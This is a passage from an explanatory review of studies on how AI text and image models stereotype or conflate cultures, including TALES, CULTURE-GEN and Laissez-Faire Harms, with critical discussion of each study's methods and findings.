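This seems to conflict with the bedtime stories, in which "heritage" and "tradition" went with minorities, but the likely explanation is that "culture" has two meanings. In a description of Paris, it refers to things like museums, which someone built and visitors can enter. In a bedtime story for an African-American child, heritage is something the character has inherited, and the story need not specify what it is. A text can therefore attribute plenty of "tradition" to a place without mentioning anyone who built anything there. This explanation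 is tentative because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but one detail of the travel experiment supports it. When PaLM 2 recommended African cities at all, it tended to do so for narrow requests, such as one for "authentic places".

### "Traditional" and explanations in brackets

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to count the word "traditional" in model output, and it is now dated because its models are from 2023. The study had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The prompts covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including music, clothing and the statue at the neighbour's front door, with 100 completions for each combination.

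Li and colleagues counted two signs that a model was treating a culture as unusual. One was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The other was an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". The answer "couscous and Merguez sausages" has neither sign.

When the topic was clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's completions for African, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained "traditional" or the culture's name. In Mistral 7B's completions, "traditional" and culture names were rarest for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries, and more common for Eastern Europe, the Middle East and most of Asia. Poland and Greece were grouped with Uzbekistan, so the split was not simply between the West and everyone else.

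When the prompt mentioned no nationality, the signs almost disappeared. The highest figure was for GPT-4's answers about food, 10% of which contained the word "traditional" or a culture's name. That comparison is not entirely fair, because a model can't repeat a nationality that the prompt doesn't contain. The comparison between countries is more reliable, because every prompt named one. But both comparisons count plain "Algerian cuisine", which is not insulting, the same way as "traditional Algerian cuisine".

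The two signs also have opposite effects on a reader. The phrase "traditional Algerian cuisine" gives the reader no information about particular dishes. When Li and colleagues compiled lists of the foods, songs and clothes that the models linked to each country, they had to discard answers such as "traditional Albanian music" because these contained no actual item. "Harira (a rich lentil soup)" names a dish and helps anyone who has never eaten it. The explanation is a problem only because models explained some countries' food much more often than others', although a reader in Algiers might equally want to know what is in a shepherd's pie.

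### Promotional style and language reserved for certain peoples

A model that describes a town in Ethiopia as "vibrant" may describe every town that way. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, an advice page by volunteer editors who look for undisclosed AI text, gives examples of this promotional style. *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) quotes the guide's list of words to watch, which includes "nestled", "breathtaking" and "rich cultural heritage", and a passage about an Ethiopian place that "stands as a vibrant town with a rich cultural heritage". Another example from the guide, quoted in The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*, describes the Algerian city of Douéra as "a dynamic hub of activity and culture". In a third, an endemic species "contributes to Hawaii's rich cultural heritage".

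A draft article described Berry Hill, a former mining site in the English city of Stoke-on-Trent, as "a symbol of community resilience, ecological renewal, and historical continuity". So models also write about "community" and "resilience" when the place is English. According to the guide, the advertising tone is worst when the subject could count as cultural heritage, wherever it is.

The guide collects striking examples, but its editors did not count how often each phrase occurs for different places, so it can't show whether models use "heritage" more often for Ethiopia than for Staffordshire. The editors also warn that people write this way, since the models learned from human writing.

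*What AI chatbots really think about Africa* (Makura, 2025), by the director of the advocacy organisation Africa No Filter, describes how the organisation asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot questions such as "Is Africa civilized?" and what news about Africa they "remembered" most. The chatbots rejected the crudest stereotypes, but they described the continent with the same few words, "resilient", "diverse" and "vibrant", and mostly mentioned news about war, coups and famine.

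The compliment "resilient" implies that something bad has happened to the people it describes. But the article is an opinion piece, and Makura doesn't report how many times the team asked each question or which versions of the chatbots they used. The article also makes no comparison with another continent, and the chatbots might well have called Europe "diverse" too.

The bedtime stories help to separate a general style from language that a model reserves for certain peoples, at least roughly, because Rooein and colleagues sent the same prompt with different labels for the parent:

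- **"Nestled" is mostly general.** In GPT-4o's stories, it went with developed countries and with European-American parents as well as with Latino ones. The other two models also used it for Asian parents.
- **"Vibrant" is more selective.** It was among the words most typical of African-American parents for both GPT-4o and Mixtral, and of South American nationalities for Mixtral. It was not among the most typical words for White parents or European nationalities in any model.
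- **"Village" is general.** Villages were the setting of 84% of the stories for Indian parents and 82% for Nigerian ones, but also of 78% for German ones. For South African parents the figure was only 43%, slightly below the 47% for Americans.

"Ancestor" looks like the clearest case of a word reserved for particular groups. It was typical of African-American parents and, less strongly, of Latino parents. It also distinguished the American Indian characters in the persona experiment by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. That experiment used a different task and some different models, so the shared result is less likely to be a coincidence.

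"Heritage" is harder to classify. It was most typical of Jewish and African-American characters, but small American towns in GPT-4o mini's homecoming stories also regain pride in their heritage. A model may use the word for anyone when the plot is about a threatened town, but for some groups even when it is about a child going to bed. The distinction matters in practice because an instruction to avoid advertising language would probably remove "nestled" but not the references to ancestors.

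### How the words pass into human writing

Aditya Vashistha, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Axios in 2026 that AI models often call all Indian food "rich and aromatic and spicy", although some of it isn't. He had already seen such words in essays by Indian writers. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States for an experiment with GPT-4o, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*.

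Each participant wrote four short texts in English, of at least 50 words each: one each on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random draw decided who received suggestions from GPT-4o. In the end, 36 Indians and 29 Americans wrote with suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without. Whenever a writer with suggestions paused, GPT-4o offered up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing tab or ignore by typing on.

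The instructions to GPT-4o named the topic but no country. Its first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. The participants accepted only 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions, but these supplied about 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. The suggestions also cut the time Indian participants needed per text from more than four and a half minutes to about three.

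| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts (1 = identical meaning) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that guessed the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the classifier, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

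The choice of subject changed little. Three of 24 Indians chose Christmas without suggestions and five of 36 with them, nearly the same share, and the drop in Indian public figures is too small to mean much in groups of this size. The emails are more interesting because they contain no festivals or dishes that could reveal a writer's background. The classifier could usually tell the unassisted emails apart, but it did little better than guessing on those written with suggestions, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote.

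Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect, and American texts closer to unassisted Indian ones by only 0.12. The difference may arise partly because the Indian participants accepted more suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that heavier reliance on AI is part of how its effects differ between countries. Texts within each country also became more alike, so some of the convergence comes from everyone using the same tool.

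None of these figures measures the use of stock words. To examine that, Agarwal and colleagues read the Indian texts and compared those on the same subject. Writing about Diwali, one participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, eating sweets for at least four days, and worshipping cows, while a participant with suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". On biryani, a participant without suggestions recommended the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and listed raita, lemon pickle and date chutney as sides. A participant with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and the way it melts in the mouth.

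These pairs illustrate the problem well, but they are weaker evidence than the numbers because different people wrote the two texts in each pair and the researchers chose the pairs as illustrations. The assisted texts also include some specific details. The Diwali one mentions painting the house and lighting *diyas*, which the unassisted writer calls "earthen lamps". In the biryani pair, the unassisted writer is the one who calls nutmeg "exotic".

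The Indian participants who received suggestions used a wider range of words than those who did not, and about as wide a range as the Americans. Their English had become richer by that measure, but no one could have told from a count of distinct words that the goddess and the date chutney were missing.

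## Details borrowed from unrelated traditions

When a model names a specific dish, garment or rite instead of using a stock phrase, it may choose one that belongs to another people. Ochieng and colleagues showed diabetes stories to readers from five African communities. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa readers each marked *sadza* as out of place in stories about their own people, because the dish is Zimbabwean.

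The mistake is smaller than it seems, because only the word is wrong. Sadza is a stiff porridge of maize meal, and Kenyans and South Africans eat much the same thing under other names. It is *ugali* in Swahili, *ngima* in Kikuyu and *kuon* in Luo, and many South Africans call it *pap*. Someone with diabetes may well wonder how much of it is safe to eat, so the food suits the story. But "sadza" comes from Shona, Zimbabwe's most widely spoken language, and it sounds foreign to a Kikuyu reader, much as the American word "trash" would to a British reader in a story about a family in Leeds.

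Some of the prompts asked whether a person with diabetes can still enjoy traditional foods, so the model needed to name a staple dish. Its training text probably contains little about what Kikuyu families call their porridge and much more about "African food" in general, so the model may have used a word it associated with the broader label. This is a guess, because Ochieng and colleagues did not trace the word to its source, but it would explain why the same word appears in stories about peoples in Kenya and at the other end of the continent.

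Ochieng and colleagues call this kind of borrowing substitution and distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model makes up a practice or a meaning. In one example of hallucination, a story used a word from the right culture, *umxhentso*, but treated this traditional Xhosa dance as a food. Models can also borrow grammar. Xichangana readers in Mozambique noticed that the Portuguese stories they read used the gerund the way Brazilians do. Models probably default to Brazilian usage because Brazil has far more Portuguese speakers than Mozambique.

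### From a broad label to a particular object

Traditions are easiest to conflate when one label covers many peoples. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) reprints a story that ChatGPT wrote when asked for "an American person who teaches a new hobby to a friend". In it, Dale, "a Native American", teaches a friend to make dreamcatchers, which come from the Ojibwe of the Great Lakes region. The story doesn't name Dale's tribe, and the United States recognises more than 570. The model used the object that outsiders most often associate with Native Americans. The label "Indigenous" is even broader, and "Indian" covers 1.4 billion people in India alone.

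Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, looked for this process in OLMo-7B, an older model whose training text anyone can search. They reused CULTURE-GEN's sentences about a neighbour to ask what people of 110 nationalities eat and wear, and collected 300 completions per nationality for each topic. They counted how many training documents linked each food or clothing item to each nationality. They generally treated an item as tied to a nationality if that link was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the nationalities for which the model generated the item.

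Most answers were items not tied to any nationality, such as chicken, rice and jeans. Items tied to another nationality made up about 11% of food answers and 4% of clothing answers. For example, the model also put South Koreans in kimonos, which were tied to Japan.

The more training documents discussed a nationality's food or clothing, the more often that food or clothing appeared in answers about other nationalities. The rank correlations were 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing, where 1 is a perfect match. Answers about nationalities with fewer documents on their food also contained more borrowed foods. For 65 of the 110 nationalities, the answers included no garment that the training text linked to that nationality.

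The default culture may also vary by model. *CulTrace* (2025) examined the internal processing of small models as they answered questions about various countries. When this processing pointed to the wrong culture, it tended to be Japan's in a Llama model and that of the United States in a Gemma model.

### What Indian readers objected to

The most detailed evidence on such faults comes from TALES. Bhagat and colleagues showed GPT-4's stories to 24 readers. Nine of them discussed the stories for an hour in three groups of three, each drawn from neighbouring places. The other 15 worked alone, highlighting passages and giving their reasons. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague sorted the comments under 18 headings, which the team then merged into the seven categories.

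| Category | In the story | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a Maharashtrian ornament | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The whole city of Pune is decorated for one wedding | "How rich is the person?" |
| Cliché | Pupils in Rajasthan wear an *angrakhi* and *lehenga* to school | These are festival clothes |
| Oversimplification | *Rangoli* patterns decorate a wedding in Kolkata | The Bengali art is called *alpana* |
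| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert at the city's edge |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title *Phuphaji* | The word means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | Maya goes to the temple and meets the priest, Father Thomas | A priest of that name would be in a church |

Conflation is not one of the seven categories in TALES. The rangoli in Kolkata counts as an oversimplification, but it is also a conflation, because a word used across much of India has replaced the Bengali one. The Father Thomas example counts as a logical error, but it also mixes two religions. Other borrowed details count as cultural inaccuracies, along with mistakes that involve no borrowing, such as the guest's ornament. TALES therefore measures how often readers found faults of all seven kinds, but not how often models conflate cultures.

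### Counting the faults in 540 stories

For the second stage, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages across India, all native speakers of the languages they checked. The researchers wrote 12 prompts based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared culture to an onion with four layers. These are typical prompts for each layer:

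- **Symbols:** a character visits a local market.
- **Heroes:** a teenager who feels cut off from their roots gets a school project about a legendary hero.
- **Rituals:** a tourist stays with a family and learns from its unfamiliar traditions.
- **Values:** a young person has to choose between a traditional value and a personal desire.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Aya 32B wrote stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages. Newer models have since replaced all six. Each annotator read five stories set in a place they knew well, 540 in all, and marked every passage that seemed wrong or out of place. They marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story or one every five sentences, and 88% of the stories contained at least one misrepresentation.

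The 88% includes any story with even a spelling mistake or a cliché that happened to be true. Only one person judged each story, so nobody checked whether that reader was too strict. Most of the prompts also asked for traditions, roots or local customs, which gave the models many chances to make mistakes. Stories on other subjects, such as a bus driver's divorce, might have contained fewer errors, or at least different ones.

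TALES also did not include stories about a Western country for comparison. *JuICE* (2026) made a similar comparison using stories, creative ideas and practical advice from three 2025 models. Two local readers and two AI models looked for cultural, linguistic and logical errors in each text, and the researchers kept only the errors that human readers confirmed. In 150 English texts per country, they found 661 errors for the United States, 815 for Bangladesh, 907 for Indonesia and 1,009 for South Korea. The texts about the United States therefore also had many errors, though roughly a fifth to a third fewer than those about the other countries. Part of that gap may reflect how strict each country's readers were.

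In TALES, stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more faults than stories in English. Stories in nine languages with less digital text, including Odia, Punjabi and Telugu, had about four times as many as the English ones. Language errors accounted for most of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, but the stories in Indian languages also mentioned fewer dishes, garments and customs, so annotators had less to dispute. The lower rates therefore don't mean that models portray Odisha better in Odia than in English.

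The size of the place had less effect, but it is more relevant to conflation. The median story set in a place with fewer than 100,000 people had one more fault than the median story set in a city of over a million, and cultural inaccuracies and factual errors rose the most. Every model except Aya followed this pattern, which is what one would expect if a model with little information about a small town filled the gaps with details from the wider region or country.

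Some of the annotators' comments describe details borrowed from neighbouring cultures. One story's menu of "authentic Andhra dishes" included *bisi bele bath*, which comes from the neighbouring state of Karnataka. A father in Odisha played the *dotara*, a stringed instrument from Bengal and Bihar, instead of the local equivalent, the *kendra*. In a story about the Bodo, an Indigenous people of Assam, the characters called their elders *deuta* and *aita*, which are Assamese rather than Bodo words. Few readers outside India would notice these mistakes, which are much subtler than the totem pole on Savai'i.

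Another story about the Bodo celebrated a great warrior named Ongzo, whom the annotator had never heard of. If the model made Ongzo up, this is an invention rather than a conflation, because the character was not taken from another people's tradition.

### Right answers to direct questions

To test whether the models made these errors simply because they lacked the information, Bhagat and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the marked passages into questions that make sense without the story. For example, one story placed a statue of the Manipuri hero Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, but the annotator pointed out that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial. GPT-4.1 turned this into a question about where in Manipur the statue is. After 61 people checked and corrected the questions, 1,683 remained, 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. This set is called TALES-QA.

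On average, the six models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. The last two columns of the table show the results of a more revealing test, which used only the questions that came from a model's own stories.

| Model | Faults per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Correct on its own errors, English | Correct on its own errors, Indian languages |
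|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 72.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 75.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 74.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 86.7% | 67.2% |

In English, a model that got something wrong in a story could correctly answer a direct question about it roughly three times out of four. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the misrepresentations occur because models fail to apply stored information when writing a story, not because they lack it.

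The conclusion is plausible, but the scores probably overstate what the models know. Of the English questions, 43% were multiple choice or true/false, so a model could sometimes guess correctly. Only 28% of the questions in Indian languages used these formats, which may explain part of the gap between the English and Indian-language scores. Some questions also asked the model to pick out the cliché from two sentences, which doesn't test knowledge about India. The models failed about a quarter of the English questions and two-fifths of those in Indian languages, so missing information remains part of the problem, especially for Aya.

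A direct question also supplies much of the information the model needs. "What is the traditional lower garment worn by Meitei women during prayer services?" specifies the people, the type of garment and the occasion. A request for a story set in Manipur specifies none of these, so the model has to come up with the skirt and the prayer while also writing a plot.

Newer models show a similar gap on a simpler task. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a French shop or phone number. The user then asked about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. After one clue, the best models in each family could name the country about 80% of the time when asked, but they chose its usual units much less reliably. Instructing the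 bigger models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap. This experiment supports the explanation, but choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is far easier than describing a wedding, so it doesn't show how often 2026 models misplace a custom.

A low number of faults is not enough to show that a model represents cultures accurately. In the table, Llama had the fewest faults per story, partly because its stories were vague and mentioned the fewest cultural items. It got a larger share of those items wrong than Gemini did. Gemini mentioned nearly twice as many items and misrepresented the smallest share, and annotators rated its stories the most relatable, at 4.1 out of 5.

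### Generated images of Indigenous Australians

Image generators conflate peoples too, as in the picture of an elderly First Nations man in a Papuan headdress. McMullan and Stasiuk attribute this to how the training images are labelled. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each belonging to a particular people and place, but a photograph of a garment or a painting may not name the group that made it. A generator trained on pictures labelled only "Indigenous" cannot tell these groups apart. McMullan and Stasiuk also cite reports that Adobe's stock library included AI-generated images of "Indigenous Australians" with random body markings that have no cultural meaning.

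The headdress is a single image from an unnamed generator. *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches* describes a larger test from May 2024, in which Leaver and Srdarov entered 55 short prompts into five image tools and collected about 700 images. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI drew a brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red earth, with Aboriginal-style motifs on the walls and a fire pit in front. The other tools produced similar contrasts. In August 2025, Leaver and Srdarov repeated the two house prompts in ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5, and again got a redbrick house and a hut, this time with dot painting in the sky.

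Modern dot painting comes from the deserts of central Australia, while artists in Arnhem Land, on the north coast, are better known for fine cross-hatching. Decorating every Aboriginal house with dots is therefore the same mistake as giving every Native American a dreamcatcher. Depictions of white Australians contain misplaced details too. One white "Australian father" was holding an iguana, which is not native to Australia.

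The explanation about labels applies fairly well to text, since much writing also refers to "Aboriginal Australians" without naming a people, and a model that learns from it will have the same difficulty. The frequency of the errors differs, because a picture of a man in a headdress has to show a particular headdress, whereas a sentence can just say "a traditional headdress". In the illustrated stories that Ochieng and colleagues tested, readers marked 26% of the image regions they selected as not connected to their culture, compared with 14% of the text passages. The comparison is rough, since one image model drew all the pictures and seven language models wrote the text.

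Unlike a picture, text can also falsely state that the headdress is a custom of the Yolŋu of Arnhem Land, and a reader may then repeat the claim.

The little evidence on text about Pacific peoples points more to vagueness than to borrowing. For *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators at Hawaiian public schools with language immersion programmes and interviewed four. One, who had used AI tools to prepare teaching materials, said that when asked to be more specific, the AI "just moves the words around". Another complained of phrases such as "in the lush tropical paradise of Hawai'i".

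### Borrowing that really happened

Cultures often borrow from one another, so a critic who treats every foreign element as a mistake will make new mistakes. Samoans eat *sapasui*, a noodle dish derived from Chinese immigrants' chop suey. The Yolŋu call money *rrupiya*, a word they learned from sailors from Makassar, in what is now Indonesia, who came every year until 1907 to collect sea cucumbers. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea turned the cricket they learned from missionaries into a game of their own, which appears in a scene discussed in the section on players and writers. A rule against foreign elements would remove all three examples and portray these peoples as isolated and stuck in the past, as Fabian complained.

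The statistics on borrowing need the same caution. Besides the kimono, Li and colleagues give three main examples of items that OLMo-7B transferred from one nationality to another: biryani from India to Pakistan, the hijab from Iran to Saudi Arabia, and *churrasco* from Brazil to Chile. Only the kimono is clearly misplaced, because Pakistanis eat biryani, many Saudi women wear a hijab, and a churrasco in Chile is a popular steak sandwich. The 11% figure for food therefore measures the extent to which the model transfers foods from the nationality that dominates the training text, and an unknown share of those foods also spread in real life.

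Local readers can be too strict as well. In one TALES story, a character called Rhea enters a hall in a red silk saree, and the annotator objected that the saree is not the traditional dress of Assamese women. That is true, but plenty of Assamese women own sarees, and the quoted sentence doesn't describe Rhea's as traditional. By contrast, the story that listed bisi bele bath among "authentic Andhra dishes" made a false claim about where the dish belongs.

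*JuICE* has separate categories for a text that draws the boundaries of a cultural concept wrongly and for one whose cultural elements clash. Both are useful for describing a conflation, but neither settles whether an odd combination has a history or a purpose. These questions help to decide:

| Question | Historical exchange | Deliberate invention | Unmarked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did these people have the thing at the time of the story? | Yes, and there is a plausible route by which it reached them | No, or the people are fictional | No |
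| How does the text present it? | As ordinary, or as something with a known origin | As strange, or as part of a world with its own rules | As the people's own custom |
| Does the story depend on it? | Not necessarily | Usually | Rarely |
| Example from Savai'i | A family eats sapasui after church | The chiefs argue over a totem pole that a visiting Tlingit carver left behind | Old Tavita sits beneath a totem pole and nobody remarks on it |

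Whether a detail belongs to a culture depends as much on the date as on the place. Sapasui suits a Samoan lunch today but not one in 1750. The dreamcatcher began with the Ojibwe, but many other Native Americans adopted it in the twentieth century, so Dale might well make one even if he were Navajo. His story is still a stereotype, because the model gave him no nation and no other interest, but we would need to know more about Dale to call it a conflation.

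Deliberate invention is harder to judge in a model's text than in a novelist's, because a model's account of what it intended is unreliable. The best evidence is the user's request and the text itself. The totem pole is reasonable if the user asked for a fantasy kingdom that mixes Samoa with Alaska, but in a story set on Savai'i, the text has to account for it in some way, even if only through a child who asks where it came from. Intention doesn't excuse everything, though, and a made-up funeral rite for a real people may offend them however carefully the author planned it.

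A detail is hardest to check when nobody has written down whether it belongs to a people's tradition. Its absence from an encyclopedia is weak evidence that it doesn't, particularly for peoples who pass on their knowledge by word of mouth. Mhasakar and colleagues interviewed a teacher in a rural town on Maui who prefers local stories to ones known throughout Hawai'i because his pupils respond to them best. He gets them from his wife, who grew up there. Retrieval (covered in the section on remedies) can't find a story that exists only in her memory, so an accurate check would have to begin by asking her.

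## The roles given to Indigenous characters

In a story by ChatGPT, a Native American named Dale teaches his friend Jon, a curious New Yorker, to make dreamcatchers. The story would be more believable if Dale were Ojibwe, but his only function would still be to enrich Jon's life. Swapping one object for another can correct a borrowed detail, but it doesn't give the character anything else to do.

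Dale's story is one of 500,000 that four researchers in the United States collected for *Laissez-Faire Harms* between August and November 2023. The stories came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all long obsolete. A two-page summary of the paper appeared at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, but it covers the same stories and no newer models.

The prompts covered 50 everyday situations: 15 in classrooms, 15 in workplaces, and 20 between partners, friends or siblings. Each situation had two versions. In one, no character depended on another (for example, a doctor works an overtime shift). In the other, one did (a doctor provides critical care for "a patient in need"). Every prompt had a 100-word limit and identified the main character or characters as American, but none mentioned race. Each model generated 1,000 responses to each prompt.

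### Guessing race from first names

The researchers used an adapted version of GPT-3.5 to extract the characters' first names, then inferred race from the names. They divided each character among racial groups in the same proportions as real people with that name. Their main source was Florida's voter rolls, on which people state their own race. About 72% of the Marias on the rolls are Hispanic, so each fictional Maria counted as 0.72 of a Hispanic character. The rolls have no separate category for Pacific Islanders, so for them the researchers used Wikipedia biographies of people from places such as Samoa, Tonga and Guam, but not Hawaii or Papua New Guinea.

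They measured omission with the stories in which nobody depended on anybody else, and subordination with the others:

representation ratio = group's share of the characters / group's share of the US population

subordination ratio = group's share of the dependent characters / group's share of the dominant characters

A representation ratio below 1 means a group makes up a smaller share of characters than of the population. White characters had a median ratio of 1.34 in the workplace stories. The medians for minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders. A subordination ratio above 1 means a group needs help more often than it gives help. In the classroom stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student who helps 364 times, a ratio of about 37.

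Neither measure works well for Indigenous characters, because many Native Americans have the same first names as other Americans. A Navajo doctor named Sarah, for example, would count as 83% White. Almost no name in the stories had more than a 10% chance of belonging to a Native American, or more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander.

The figure of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders is misleading because it adds up tiny fractions of characters with names like John. It doesn't mean that the models wrote about two-thirds as many Pacific Islanders as expected. Pacific Islanders made up about 0.4% of the people in the Wikipedia data and 0.4% of the US population, so names drawn at random from Wikipedia would score about 1. The models also produced too few distinctive Indigenous names to calculate subordination ratios for Indigenous characters, so the largest ratios in the paper, some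 over 100, concern other groups.

### Patients, hobby teachers and history lessons

The researchers also searched the stories for the names of peoples, which is more informative. They found "Native American" in 109 stories, "Inuit" in 13, "Navajo" in 8, "Cherokee" in 7 and "Choctaw" in one. These names therefore appeared in at most 138 of the 500,000 stories. Searches for "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander", "Samoa", "Chamorro", "Tlingit", "Yup'ik" and several other terms found no characters.

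These numbers look worse than they are, since there is little reason to mention anyone's ancestry in a 100-word story about a doctor's overtime. The search also left out many peoples, including the Lakota, the Hopi and the Tongans. But the stories that did mention a people did so in very few ways. Of the 109 stories with "Native American", 68 mentioned Native Americans only as a historical topic for the classroom. In 18 of the 19 stories that put a Native American in the dominant role, the character taught somebody an old-fashioned hobby. In 12 of the 13 stories with "Inuit", the Inuit character was a sick patient.

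Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, looked again at the 150,000 classroom stories. Only 47 mentioned Native Americans, and more than three-quarters of those presented them as objects of historical study. In one, a student called Amy writes empathetic essays about "displaced Native Americans" and Civil War soldiers. The 68 history lessons can't all come from these 47 classroom stories, so that count may include workplace stories about teachers.

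Real American classrooms also focus on the Native American past. Fryberg and Eason (2024) report in *Oh, the places you'll go* that 87% of the references to Native Americans in the 50 states' academic standards concern the time before 1900. A model that mentions Native Americans mainly in history lessons is thus repeating a pattern that many of its users learned at school.

### How the researchers coded the stereotypes

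Two of the researchers then read the stories that mentioned Indigenous people and a selection of stories about other minorities, looking for three stereotypes as defined in earlier scholarship.

The first role was the noble savage, pure and close to nature, which the paper links to the belief that Indigenous identity belongs to the past. In its main example, a story written by GPT-4, a doctor called James treats an Inuit elder with a heart condition in a remote Alaskan village. James works by lantern light with rudimentary equipment. The elder never speaks, but he recovers and thanks James with a smile.

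A white saviour is a well-meaning white person who rescues people of colour and gets the credit for their achievements. In a story by Claude 2.0, Jamal has lost his job and is struggling to feed his three children. A social worker named Sara arranges grocery deliveries, free summer meals and a payment plan with the power company, and Jamal says he doesn't know what his family would have done without her.

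The perpetual foreigner is a character from a minority that the story portrays as outsiders in American society. In an example from Claude 2.0, John, the star of the Spanish class, tutors Maria, a native Spanish speaker who has recently moved from Mexico.

Some of the models' stories portray Indigenous Americans as foreigners. James has to cope with "unfamiliar cultural practices" and concludes that borders do not define humanity, although Alaska is part of the United States. In a story by GPT-3.5, "an adventurous American" called Sarah visits a remote Alaskan village and teaches her Inuit friend Aana how to fish through the ice.

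The two coders applied the definitions to 24 stories and initially agreed on 75% of them. Most disagreements arose because the scheme allowed only one label per story, but many stories about Native Americans fitted both the noble savage and white saviour stereotypes. The coders then allowed multiple labels and reached a consensus.

This consensus is weak evidence that other readers would choose the same labels, because both coders co-wrote the paper and knew the collection well. They also inferred that the saviours were white from names such as James, which many Black Americans also have. 24 stories are far too few to show how common each stereotype is. The counts of patients and hobby teachers are more reliable, since it takes little interpretation to see that a character is ill.

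### Why praise and pity produce the same character

Dale is flatteringly portrayed as wise and generous, and the Inuit elder is demeaningly portrayed as helpless, but each man matters to his story only for what he does for an outsider. Dale gives Jon an unusual hobby and a wider view of the world, and his reward is watching Jon enjoy it. The elder's grateful smile makes James's exhaustion worthwhile. We never learn what Dale does for a living, whether the elder has children, or whether either man has ever disagreed with anyone.

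This pattern can persist in a modern setting. In a GPT-4 story, a social worker named Alice, most of whose clients are Navajo, drives an old Jeep through a snowstorm to bring food and medicine to a stranded family. She also fights an indifferent bureaucracy for money to treat opioid addiction. None of the Navajo characters has a name or does anything about the addiction.

AI-generated stories can stereotype Indigenous characters even when the characters succeed. Vassel and colleagues quote a GPT-4 story about Ben, a Native American student in a suburb of Chicago who wins a national economics competition and a full scholarship to Harvard. Unlike most Indigenous characters in such stories, Ben has a teacher and a talent. But the story introduces him as someone who "defied stereotypes" and ends with him inspiring people "back home", so it treats his skill at economics as remarkable because he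 is Native American. Vassel and colleagues report that stories about Native American students in science, technology and economics overwhelmingly treated their success as incredibly rare. They deliberately quoted the most egregious stories they found, so Ben's may not be typical.

The prompts account for part of the pattern. A story about a doctor who saves a patient needs a patient, and 100 words leave little room to show what the patient thinks. In another GPT-4 story from the same prompt, a Dr Anderson travels to rural Appalachia and saves a patient who also does nothing but smile gratefully. GPT-4 therefore uses the silent, thankful patient as a stock figure for other people too. However, all 13 stories with Inuit characters put them in the dependent role, and none made an Inuit character the doctor. Thirteen is a small number, but the prompts included many other roles that Inuit characters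 could have filled.

One way to spot the problem is to ask what the Indigenous character would be doing if the outsider had never arrived. From the story, we know only that the elder would be dying. He could instead be a retired mechanic who argues with James about the dose and wants to be home in time for his granddaughter's basketball tournament. The story would meet the request just as well, because he would still be ill and James would still treat him.

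### Newer models and named peoples

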